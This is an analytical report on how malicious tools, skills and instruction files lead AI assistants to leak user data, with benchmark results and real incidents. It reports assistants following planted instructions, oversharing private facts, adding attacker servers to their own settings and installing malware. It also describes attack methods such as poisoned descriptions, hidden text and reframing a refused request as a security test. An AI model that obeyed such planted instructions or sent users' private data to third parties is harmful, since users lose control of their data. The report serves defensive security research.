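The model has access to a tool's stated reason for requesting data, but not to what the provider does with the data. A field for "background needed for accuracy" could be legitimate in a tool that checks for interactions between medicines, since the answer depends on the user's other medicines and illnesses. A translation tool might need the preceding sentences. The same field would look odd in a weather tool, but its provider might offer advice about sun exposure to people with certain illnesses.

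Jia and colleagues, whose attack relied on this uncertainty, note that existing detectors can miss such a request because they tend to look for explicit commands or suspicious wording.

### Text without a list of permitted recipients

If the model makes the wrong choice, the host application could still refuse to send the arguments. But it usually checks only the format of a call, so three paragraphs of medical history in the location field would pass.

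The application would need to know where the information came from and who is allowed to have it to judge whether the provider should receive those paragraphs. When it adds an email to the context, it normally doesn't include a list of permitted recipients. Even if it kept such a list, it would have trouble matching the list to the arguments, because the model can reword what it has read. If the model turned "I have lupus" into "the user has an autoimmune condition", a search for the original sentence would find nothing. Information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go, is an attempt to solve this problem.

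A set of tests for assistants that handle private data shows how much information such a check would need. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, describe each protected fact as

a = (s, t, d, v, R),

where *s* is the person the fact is about, *t* is the type of information, *d* is a description of it, *v* is the fact itself and *R* is the set of people who should not receive it. They also list the information that the assistant may share, and they check that this is enough to complete the task. An ordinary host application has no such entry for the woman's lupus, and she would have to supply one for every sensitive fact she mentioned.

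### When is it right to pass something on?

The same fact can be right to send to one recipient and wrong to send to another, so a list of secrets wouldn't be enough to decide what may leave the system. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, contextual integrity, accounts for this. It holds that a flow of information is proper if it follows the social norms of the setting. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists five things that characterise a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is passed on (the transmission principle).

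Suppose a woman tells her assistant that she gets a rash in the sun. The assistant could send this symptom to her clinic's booking tool or to a weather tool.

| | Clinic's booking tool | Weather tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Her assistant | Her assistant |
| Recipient | Her clinic | A weather company |
| Person concerned | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | A symptom | A symptom |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to arrange treatment | To get a forecast |

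The clinic can use the symptom to choose the right doctor, but the weather company doesn't need it to report whether the sky is cloudy. If the woman had instead asked for a service that plans walks around her sensitivity to sunlight, sending it the symptom could be proper. The assistant therefore has to work out what she wants and what each tool needs, possibly without either being written down anywhere.

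Assistants can send unnecessary data even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *AgentRaft* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to email the total cost of an order. If the assistant attaches the full invoice, it also sends the itemised personal details. In the *ToolMinimize* (2026) tests, the average tool call contained 5.88 pieces of sensitive information, about 3.7 of them unnecessary. Medical details appeared even in calls about travel and finance. Results were almost identical across the four model profiles tested. The paper takes this as a sign that the problem is structural, but the way the test cases were built could also explain the similarity.

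Guo and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and the software around it on 936 tasks. The tasks used 11 kinds of application, including email, calendars and shared documents, filled with invented data. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update to send to the hiring manager about a job candidate. GPT-6 Astra found a sensitive background check while gathering the information and included it in the update.

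The researchers never asked for protected facts, but they worded the instructions to make oversharing more likely, for instance by asking for a message the recipient could understand without other documents. Another model then checked whether any protected fact had reached someone who shouldn't have it. The table shows five of the 12 results.

| Model and surrounding software | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
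|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, because the researchers kept only tasks in which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something. The study also tested leaks to people, such as the hiring manager, rather than to tool providers. Comparisons within the table are more informative. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was about 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so the surrounding software matters as well as the model.

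The assistants protected obvious secrets better than ordinary personal details. On average they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. They also leaked medical records less often than more general information. An assistant might therefore withhold the word "lupus" but leak a booking at a rheumatology clinic, which suggests much the same thing.

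Other tests without a malicious tool found similar problems. In *CI-Work* (2026), nine models broke the norms in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases involving office tasks. *Capable but Careless* (2026) reports that 12 of 15 assistants failed more than half of its scenarios, and that some of the assistants best at completing tasks were among the worst at protecting data.

A model's answer about whether an information flow is proper may not predict what the model will do. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models judged written scenarios, and later research on the gap between those judgements and the models' behaviour. For example, an assistant might correctly say that a weather company should not be told about a user's rash, then mention the rash when requesting a forecast.

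### Why user approval is a weak check

The host application can leave the decision to the user by showing each call before sending it. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and Willison urged developers to treat this as a requirement. None of the studies cited here measured how often people notice a harmful call, so the case against relying on user approval rests on demonstrations and on what checking each call demands of the user.

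In the Cursor demonstrations, the dialog hid the stolen key and pushed the stolen WhatsApp messages out of view. Developers can fix that by showing the arguments in full. But a tool may have a good reason to receive a document of several thousand words, and the user would have to read all of it to find one sentence about lupus. A provider can also have the model encode the data first. Willison's example is base64, a standard way to write data using letters, digits and a few symbols. The user could then see the whole argument without recognising what it contained.

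Users are less likely to read each dialog carefully when they see many of them. An assistant that carries out long tasks may make dozens of calls, nearly all of them harmless. If a user reads one dialog in ten closely, there is a 90% chance that they won't closely read the dialog for a single harmful call. A malicious tool with a trigger may need only one such call.

Even a user who reads everything has to decide whether the tool needs the data, the same question the model got wrong. The only explanation available may be the tool's own description, which may list the data as essential. Users can usually only allow or refuse the whole call, so protecting one sentence could mean abandoning the task. Approval probably works better for rare and obvious decisions, such as whether to send a message to an unfamiliar phone number.

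### Can training solve the problem?

Security specialists call a program a confused deputy if it has permissions that an attacker lacks and the attacker can trick it into using them. The woman's assistant is a confused deputy because it can read her conversation, which the weather provider can't, and the provider's text can lead it to pass the conversation on. Developers can fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so developers can only reduce the risk.

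Willison warned in April 2025 against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. A malicious tool supplies both the instructions and the way to send data out, so the combination is complete once the user mentions something private.

Some evidence supports the more hopeful view that training can make models reliable enough. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a paper by three employees of the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on instructions planted in tool responses, such as the text of an email or a support ticket. On average, the models resisted 69.6% of the planted instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of them in five runs and GPT 5.4 resisted 97.2%, while Qwen 3 235B, an open model, resisted 5.4%. If all these models read their context as one sequence of tokens, that shared design can't explain the differences,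 and training probably accounts for much of them.

Warning the models about tool responses in the system prompt also helped. On average, they resisted 63.4% of the planted instructions without a warning and 76.2% with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen 3 235B hardly changed.

A perfect score in such a test doesn't show that a model will never fail. By a standard statistical rule, a model that passes all 1,824 scenarios with planted instructions could still fail about 0.16% of similar cases. A determined attacker could also go beyond similar cases and try thousands of descriptions, as Jia and colleagues did. The test covered tool responses but not tool definitions, where a request for data may not conflict with anything the user has said.

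David C concludes that developers should assume an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and should limit the damage with ordinary program rules that don't depend on the model's judgement. He also mentions a principle, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. Under a strict version of this rule, one untrusted tool would cut the assistant off from the user's private data even if the model never called it, because the model reads every tool definition before it does anything else.

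The two views differ mainly over how much reliability is enough. One user might accept a 0.1% chance that a conversation leaks. At that rate, a provider whose tool was in a million conversations would still collect a thousand of them.

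## How common is it, in tests and in use?

In tests, models often do what a malicious tool's provider wants, at rates from under 1% to 100% depending on the attack, the model and what the researchers count as success. Outside tests, security companies have found hundreds of malicious packages made for assistants, including one that copied users' emails to its publisher. But none of the reports cited here identifies a victim whose conversation a model leaked because of instructions hidden in a tool.

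### A test built on real servers

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built 1,312 test cases around 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each case, they added one poisoned tool to a real server's tools, put all the definitions in the model's system prompt and gave the model an ordinary request. They then recorded which tools the model called and with what arguments.

They wrote three kinds of poisoned tool, with these average success rates:

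- **Imitation of a common function, such as telling the time (36.7%).** When the user wants that function, the description directs the model to do something harmful with another tool.
- **False background process, such as a security check (26.7%).** The description directs the model to take the harmful action whenever the user requests something related, such as creating a file.
- **Rule about another tool's arguments (46.7%).** For example, the description directs the model to replace the recipient of every email.

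The third kind may work best because the model still calls the tool that the user's request needs and alters only one value.

The researchers tested 16 models. They tested four of them both with and without reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it acts. Across these 20 configurations, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average. They succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%), DeepSeek-R1 (70.9%) and Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft (70.2%), and least often against Qwen3-14B without reasoning (5.1%).

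Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the malicious instruction and done what the user wanted. A low success rate in this test therefore doesn't mean a model recognised the danger.

A successful attack in MCPTox doesn't always leak data. In one example, the poisoned description makes the model read a private key file before it creates a new document. The key is then in the model's context, but the provider would need another step to obtain it. A redirected email does deliver data to the attacker. Wang and colleagues list privacy leakage among the risks, but they report success by model and type of attack, so the 36.5% isn't a rate of data theft.

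The attack's success depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. Wang and colleagues took instructions from InjecAgent, an older test that plants them in tool responses, and moved them into tool descriptions. Qwen3-8B with reasoning followed only 0.1% of these, compared with 41.8% of the instructions written for MCPTox. They suggest that the older instructions failed because they named an action without saying when to take it. An instruction in a tool's response is the latest thing the model has read, whereas one in a description is part of a long list.

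More forceful wording helped much less. Adding an opening that told the model to ignore all earlier instructions raised the average success rate by 2.6 percentage points. Marking the instruction as important lowered the success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 42.2% to 9.3% for false background processes and from 47.7% to 6.4% for altered arguments.

### Newer models and a newer kind of test

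All the models in MCPTox date from mid-2025 or earlier. Jia and colleagues tested several later models with ContextLeak, an attack that aims to get the user's context into a malicious tool's arguments. They trained the attack only against assistants running Qwen-3-8B, then tried the finished tools on assistants running other models.

| Model | Prompt: selection rate | Prompt: score | Conversation: selection rate | Conversation: score | Tool list: selection rate | Tool list: share revealed |
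|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

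The scores and the share of the tool list cover only users for whom the model called the malicious tool. In all three tests, every model called it for more than half of the users and usually passed on most of what the attacker wanted when it did. The prompt score averaged over all users is 0.59 for GPT-4.1, 0.67 for GPT-5.1 and 0.74 for GPT-5-mini.

A test of coding assistants also produced high rates. Programmers usually include a README file with their software to explain how to install it, and coding assistants often follow its steps. Someone who writes a malicious README can also run the server that receives the data, as a malicious tool provider can. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 README files from public software projects. The researchers added a harmful step to each, such as uploading local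 files under the pretence of synchronising them.

The tests covered assistants running Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Instructions written as direct commands succeeded about 84% of the time, more often than suggestions did. Jia and colleagues deliberately avoided commands in their tool descriptions, but a README normally consists of commands, so one more doesn't look out of place. When the harmful step was in a document two links away from the README, the attack succeeded in about 91% of tests.

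People didn't spot the instructions either. Fifteen participants reviewed three files each and flagged anything unusual. The published percentages imply that they flagged nothing in 24 of the 45 reviews, commented on grammar or wording in 18, and suggested in three that something might be wrong, though they never identified the attack. The sample is small, but it suggests that careful reading alone would miss many harmful steps.

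### Do stronger models comply more?

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Jia and colleagues make a similar claim about more capable and more recent models, but their results only partly support it.

The clearest evidence that stronger models are more vulnerable is that MCPTox's attacks succeeded more often with reasoning than without, by 22 to 35 percentage points for each of the four Qwen3 models. Very weak models resisted attacks relatively well because they used tools poorly in general. In Jia and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B chose the right tool for only 18% of ordinary tasks and the malicious tool for 43% of users in the prompt test, compared with 58% and 82% for Qwen-3.5-9B.

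Size gives a less consistent picture. The Qwen3 models with reasoning had these success rates in MCPTox:

| Model | Billions of parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 50.6% |

Wang and colleagues point to the rise from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion one, but the 14-billion model did better than both, and the largest model did better than the 32-billion one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 34.3%, less than half that of Phi-4, a much smaller and less capable model.

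ContextLeak doesn't rise steadily across OpenAI's models either. In the prompt test, the newer GPT-5.1 selected the malicious tool more often than GPT-4.1 but less often than the smaller GPT-5-mini. In the conversation test, the three rates were almost the same. With about 200 users in a test, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Only the tool-list test shows a clear increase from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.1. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, selected the tool more often than any of them in the prompt and conversation tests, possibly because the attackers had practised on an earlier model from the same family.

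These results fit a narrower claim, that a model needs some skill with tools before a malicious tool can make it do anything complicated. Improving a very weak model until it is competent can therefore increase the risk. Among competent models, the developer's training probably matters more than general ability. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are both far more capable than Phi-4. Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction planted in a tool response in HiddenLayer's tests, and Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 selected the ContextLeak tool in only 22 of 100 tasks.

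### Why success rates can't be ranked

The researchers counted different things, so their results don't show which attack is the most dangerous.

| Test | Where the instruction was | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox | Tool description | The model used a legitimate tool for the harmful action | 5.1% to 72.8%, by model |
| ContextLeak, prompt test | Tool name and description | The model called the malicious tool | 60% to 92%, by model |
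| Log-To-Leak | Description of a companion tool | The model called the logging tool just before answering | 63% to 100%, by model and server |
| README benchmark | Installation guide | The assistant carried out the harmful step | About 84% for direct commands |

Suppose a poisoned weather tool makes an assistant send it the whole conversation in which the woman in New York mentions her lupus. Jia and colleagues would count this as a success for the attacker, but Wang and colleagues would count it as a failure, because they were testing attacks that act through other tools and here the model called the poisoned tool directly. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures Wang and colleagues analysed. If the poisoned tool had been remote, each of those calls would have sent its provider some data.

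Wang and colleagues would count an attack as successful if the assistant read a private key with a legitimate file tool and then stopped, even though the provider had received nothing.

The studies also divide by different totals. Wang and colleagues use

attack success rate = N(successful attacks) / N(valid replies),

where N counts test cases. If a model follows the attacker in 30 of 100 cases and produces unusable output in another 40, its rate is 30/60, or 50%. Jia and colleagues calculate the selection rate over all users, so they would report 30% for the same behaviour. The choice matters most for weak models, which write many unusable calls.

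The teams also put different amounts of effort into their attacks. Jia and colleagues tried more than 150,000 descriptions on simulated users before their final test. Wang and colleagues had language models draft their poisoned tools, then corrected the drafts by hand. If the two attacks had different rates on the same model, the reason might only be that one team worked longer on its descriptions.

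GPT-5 called the false logging tool in every GitHub run of Log-To-Leak, but in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark it almost never obeyed responses that imitated a user's message. Its results depend heavily on the test, so neither one measures how often it obeys malicious tools in general.

Some benchmarks test the software around the model as well as the model itself. *MCPSecBench* (2025) includes a connection program with a known flaw that lets a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) uses four attacks to test the defences of host applications, for example whether they stop a tool from obtaining private files through a hidden parameter. A high attack success rate in such a test may reflect a bug in the surrounding software that its developer can fix without changing the model.

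Results from one study are easier to compare because the researchers used the same attack and the same definition of success. But these results don't show how many users lose data, which also depends on how many people install malicious tools and how often they use them.

### How postmark-mcp copied emails

Postmark delivers email for other companies' software, and a legitimate project on GitHub lets assistants send email through it. Someone copied that project's code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the publisher added one line of code that sent him a blind copy of every email that went through the copied version.

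The publisher released 15 versions before adding the line in version 1.0.16. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* dates that update to 17 September 2025. The security company Koi Security flagged it. Postmark said it had no connection with the package and its own service remained secure, and told users to remove the package immediately.

The accounts differ on whether the publisher manipulated the model. The Stack describes the addition as a line of code that "told agents" to copy the emails, which sounds like a hidden instruction. SC Media's account suggests that it was ordinary code in the server, which is more likely. If so, the model writes the recipient, subject and message as it would for a legitimate email tool, and the server's code adds the publisher's address as a hidden recipient before passing the email on.

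The model does nothing wrong in this sequence. A user who checked the arguments before approving the call would see the right recipient and message. Even a model that never followed malicious instructions would have leaked the email, because any email tool has to receive the text it sends.

Koi Security blamed a common habit of installing strangers' tools and giving them full permission to send emails, read databases and run commands. A malicious package in ordinary software can do the same kind of damage, but an assistant makes it worse by using the tool repeatedly without anyone checking each step.

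Users were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. That isn't the number of victims, since one person can download a package several times and some people may never have run the malicious version. None of these accounts names a victim or gives the number of emails the publisher received.

### Malicious skills in public registries

Hidden instructions play a larger part in attacks that use agent skills. Anyone can publish a skill, and one marketplace listed more than 40,000 within months of the format's appearance in late 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026). Most came from the public, and nobody vetted them.

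The article also describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers placed more than 300 malicious skills on a single marketplace. The skills' instructions told the assistant to download and run a program, supposedly as a routine part of the set-up. The program then looked for browser passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Once it was running, the attackers no longer needed the model to copy anything into an argument, because the program stole the data itself.

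Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology later tested security scanners on 1,613 malicious skills from a marketplace archive. That number confirms that there are more than a handful of malicious skills, but it can't show what share of all skills is malicious. The researchers chose only skills that at least one detector had already flagged, so their sample also leaves out any that every detector missed.

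A campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel, comes closer to a provider using a model to collect data. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports the findings of Zenity Labs, a security research group. The attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless until enough people had downloaded them. The attackers then added instructions for the assistant to gather SSH keys, database passwords and other credentials and send them to the attackers with details of the computer.

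One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but Zenity Labs couldn't say how many people lost data. The total counts repeated installs by the same user. It may also include many installs from before the attackers added the malicious instructions, and users who never updated those harmless copies might have been safe. An assistant could also have refused the instructions or lacked access to the files.

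Zenity Labs found dozens of other skills that were malicious or behaved dangerously. About 30% of the dangerous skills it identified used Claude Code and OpenClaw to install malware. It also found hundreds of empty packages whose names the attackers seemed to have reserved for later. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills it reported, but removing a skill from the registry doesn't delete installed copies.

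### The instruction file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security reported an attack that began with a file called AGENTS.md. Developers put files with this name in a project's folder to give coding assistants standing instructions. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) separates what the company found on a customer's computer from what its researchers tested afterwards.

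Forever Security found a real attempt to manipulate a coding assistant on a customer's computer. A malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder was disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The file named function-color, a malicious npm package from a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. A coding assistant tried to install the package, but Forever Security's software blocked it. The company reported no stolen data, and nobody knew how the file had reached the folder.

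The researchers then reconstructed the rest of the attack. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. In their test, this happened as the user left the page, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it added a server called "project tools" to its own settings and then installed the package.

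The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. In most of them, the researchers replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opened a calculator. They ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. The file's length also helped. Codex refused a short request to install the package, but followed the request when it was buried in 13 kilobytes of dull guidelines.

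The changed settings applied to every later project. An attacker who plants a file starts with no connection to the user, but once the settings change, their server loads in each new session, much as a malicious provider's server would if the user had installed it.

The researchers tested Claude Code with a file they wrote themselves. In it, they asked the assistant to change a setting so that its requests would go through the attacker's server, which they presented as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code made the change in about half of the attempts. Its requests then sent that server the user's login token, which keeps the user signed in. The researchers used a captured token to take over the account. The attacker receives the whole request, as in the AgentSmith attack. Forever Security didn't report finding this version on anyone's computer.

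The company says about half of its customers run a coding assistant in the Downloads folder, which suggests many people are exposed to this kind of attack. But its customers may not be typical, and the company didn't report how often it found malicious files.

### Flaws, demonstrations and unnecessary collection

Some alarming statistics concern vulnerable tools rather than tools designed to steal data. Check Point Research examined 10,000 MCP servers for a 2026 report and found security problems in 40% of them, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*. An honest provider can write a server with a security flaw, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how many servers were malicious.

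Check Point also found leaks that involved no attacker. Among about 46,500 published software packages, 428 included a Claude Code settings file that the developer had published by mistake. About 33 of those files, or one in 13, contained working passwords or keys.

The report also describes a real break-in, in which one person used Claude Code to attack nine Mexican government agencies. When Claude refused, the attacker wrote instructions presenting the work as a security test and put them in a file that Claude Code reads at the start of each session. The instructions were part of a real theft, but the assistant's own user wrote them and the victims were other organisations.

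Another sample came from an attack on programmers. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file in what looked like a coding exercise, stored in a folder used by the code editor Cursor. Opening the project could download and run the attacker's code. An analyst at Google's security company Mandiant confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to a group it already tracked. The editor processes the file as a setting, so the attack doesn't depend on persuading a model.

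Researchers' demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but they don't involve real victims. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of its assistant Claude Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use it to steal a file. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* describes a document disguised as a skill, with instructions hidden in tiny white text on a white background. When the user asked Claude to apply the skill to a folder, Claude uploaded the largest file to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. The software around the assistant restricted which websites Claude could contact, but it allowed Anthropic's upload service. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku and, in a related test, got customer data from Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's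 most capable model.

Providers can also openly collect more data than they need. Iqbal and colleagues counted 35 ChatGPT plugins, about one in eight of those they examined, as potential harvesters of user data. The count doesn't show how many of them abused that opportunity. This kind of collection may reach far more users than tool poisoning does, because a provider can do it openly and stay in a directory if nobody enforces the rules.

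### How many cases match the attack?

A case fully matches the attack if a tool's provider hides instructions in the tool, the model follows them, and the provider receives the user's data as a result. The reported cases compare as follows.

| Case | How data left or could leave | Did hidden instructions direct the model? | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | The server copied emails | Probably not | Working theft code; number of victims unknown |
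| ClawHavoc skills | A program stole credentials | Yes, to run the program | Working malware; number of victims unknown |
| skills.sh skills | The assistant collected and sent credentials | Yes | Large number of installs; number of victims unknown |
| AGENTS.md file | A malicious package would have run | Yes | One attempt, blocked |
| Claude Cowork | The assistant uploaded a file | Yes | Demonstration only |

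The skills.sh campaign is the only case outside a laboratory that closely matches this kind of attack, since the skills' authors wrote the instructions and were to receive the data. But they wanted credentials from files, and Zenity Labs didn't establish how many assistants followed the instructions. These reports include no confirmed theft in which a tool definition made a model copy a user's conversation into the tool's arguments.

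The true number could be higher. Security companies mostly find malicious packages by examining published files or watching what happens on customers' computers. A remote provider doesn't publish its server's code, and a tool call that sends the conversation in its arguments looks like any other call unless someone reads the arguments.

Attackers may also have little need for the technique so far. A stolen password or key can give immediate access to money or other systems, while someone has to read a stolen conversation to find out whether it is worth anything. A package that runs on the user's computer can often take files with ordinary code, which is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets a tool's description. The provider of a remote tool can't run code on the user's computer, so hidden instructions would be most useful to a remote provider that wants what people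 tell their assistants.

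## Can malicious tools be kept out?

A user, a company or a registry can check a tool before an assistant runs it. Some scanners are good at finding code that sends data to an attacker. But in Jia and colleagues' tests, four text scanners missed nearly every malicious description that ContextLeak generated. Remote tools are the hardest to check, because only the provider can see what runs on its server.

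| Check | What it can find | What it can miss | Does it work on a remote server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the definition | Requests that make no sense for the task | Requests with a plausible reason | Yes, if the host application shows the full text |
| Scanning the text | Commands and suspicious wording | Requests without either | Yes |
| Analysing the code | Code that copies or sends data | A persuasive description with ordinary code | Only if the provider shares the code, and it may run something else |
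| Comparing fingerprints | Any change to an approved definition | A malicious first version; malicious responses | Yes |
| Vetting the publisher | Impostors and known offenders | A real company that collects too much | Yes |

People can read a tool's definition without special software. If they notice that a weather tool requests medical background, they can ask why it needs that information. But host applications often show only a summary of the definition, and if the definition gives a reason for the request that persuades a model, it may persuade a person too.

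### Four text scanners and ContextLeak

Jia and colleagues gave four detectors 200 malicious descriptions written by ContextLeak and 200 descriptions of benign tools. The detectors work in different ways:

- PromptGuard, from Meta, is a small model trained on a large collection of malicious prompts.
- DataSentinel tells a language model to repeat a secret key and gives it the description to read. If the model doesn't repeat the key, something in the description has probably distracted it.
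- PromptArmor asks a reasoning model whether the description is malicious.
- MCPScan, from Ant Group, has a language model label the description as malicious, suspect or safe. It can also analyse code, but the test tools contained only harmless placeholder code.

The table shows how often each detector missed malicious descriptions for each attacker goal, and how often it flagged benign ones.

| Detector | Missed: user's prompt | Missed: conversation | Missed: tool list | False alarms |
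|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 99% | 100% | 1–2% |
| DataSentinel | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0–1% |
| PromptArmor | 100% | 97% | 98% | 0% |
| MCPScan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |

A program that approved every tool would raise no false alarms, so a low false alarm rate alone doesn't show that a detector works. In the conversation test, PromptGuard flagged 1% of the malicious descriptions and 1% of the benign ones, so its warnings didn't help tell them apart. PromptArmor did slightly better, catching about 3% of the malicious descriptions with no false alarms.

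Most of the misses probably occurred because the descriptions contained no overt command. DataSentinel, for example, relies on the model following instructions in the suspicious text instead of repeating the key. A description that only presents the user's conversation as useful input contains no competing instruction for the model to follow.

The researchers who developed the attack also ran this test, so they had an interest in the detectors failing. However, some of them had helped develop DataSentinel and PromptArmor, and the team used MCPScan's published detection prompt word for word. They also hadn't trained ContextLeak to avoid detectors. An attacker who did so might leave PromptArmor with even fewer successes.

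Text scanning may still be useful despite this result. These detectors might catch a blunt instruction to copy a private key, which the test didn't include. A scanner could also check whether a tool requests more data than its stated job requires, instead of looking for malice. A weather tool that requests the whole conversation should fail that check even if its description is politely worded, but a medical advice tool would be harder to judge.

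### Models trained to ignore planted instructions

If a scanner misses the tool, the model might still not use it. Jia and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each version chose the malicious tool in the prompt test, and how well it used benign tools when there was no attack. GPT-4o scored the quality of the arguments from 1 to 10.

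| Version | Chose the malicious tool | Chose the right benign tool | Quality of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 18% | 3.55 |
| StruQ | 8% | 15% | 2.83 |
| SecAlign | 10% | 17% | 2.57 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 42% | 17% | 3.30 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that StruQ and SecAlign were safer mainly because their training made them worse at using tools. That can't fully explain SecAlign's result, because it chose the right tool almost as often as the original model did but chose the malicious one less than a quarter as often. The arguments it passed to tools were clearly worse, though, and the original model was so poor at using tools that the experiment is weak evidence of how a capable assistant with similar training would behave.

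### Scanning the code

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied the other half of a malicious tool, its code. They listed 13 harmful behaviours, including sending a tool's arguments to an attacker, stealing saved files and encrypting the user's data, and had language models write tools that carried them out. Three of the researchers also worked on ContextLeak.

A separate program then checked each tool by running it in a closed test environment. For the theft of arguments, it gave the tool some known text and accepted the tool only if a test server received exactly the same text. It also rejected tools that were too similar to earlier ones, so that a scanner couldn't find them all by recognising a single example. The similarity of two programs A and B is

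similarity = Σ min(Aₛ, Bₛ) / Σ max(Aₛ, Bₛ),

where Aₛ and Bₛ are the number of times a code structure *s* appears in each program, and the sums cover all the structures. Suppose one program contains two loops of a certain kind and one file operation, and another contains one of each. The smaller counts add up to 2 and the larger ones to 3, so the similarity is 2/3, or about 0.67. The researchers rejected anything above 0.7.

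They produced 1,300 tools, 100 for each behaviour. The safety training of commercial models didn't prevent this. With models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a working malicious tool cost between one and four cents on average to produce.

An attacker would be more likely to hide such code in a useful tool. The researchers therefore collected 10,573 real tools from three public listing sites and inserted a malicious function into 5,727 of them, placed so that it would run on every call. They tested 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all of them did both their advertised job and the harmful one. The remaining 4,846 tools, from 1,147 code repositories, served as benign examples.

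The table shows how the scanners handled code that sends a tool's arguments to an attacker. False alarm rates varied with the type of benign tool, so the last column gives a range.

| Scanner | Missed: purely malicious tools | Missed: altered real tools | False alarms on benign repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 50% | 16.8% | 50.6–82.4% |
| Semgrep | 100% | 62.6% | 8.2–26.7% |
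| Tencent A.I.G | 29% | 46.9% | 22.2–47.1% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 5% | 13.6% | 0–1.9% |
| Ant Group MCPScan | 96% | 66.0% | 25.7–58.8% |
| All six combined | 5% | 9.3% | 50.6–82.4% |

VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs, detected none of these tools. Cisco's scanner, which uses a language model to examine tools, did far better than the others. Combining all six scanners caught a few more of the altered tools but also wrongly flagged about two thirds of the benign repositories. Two of the researchers inspected 200 tools that the combined scanner had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious.

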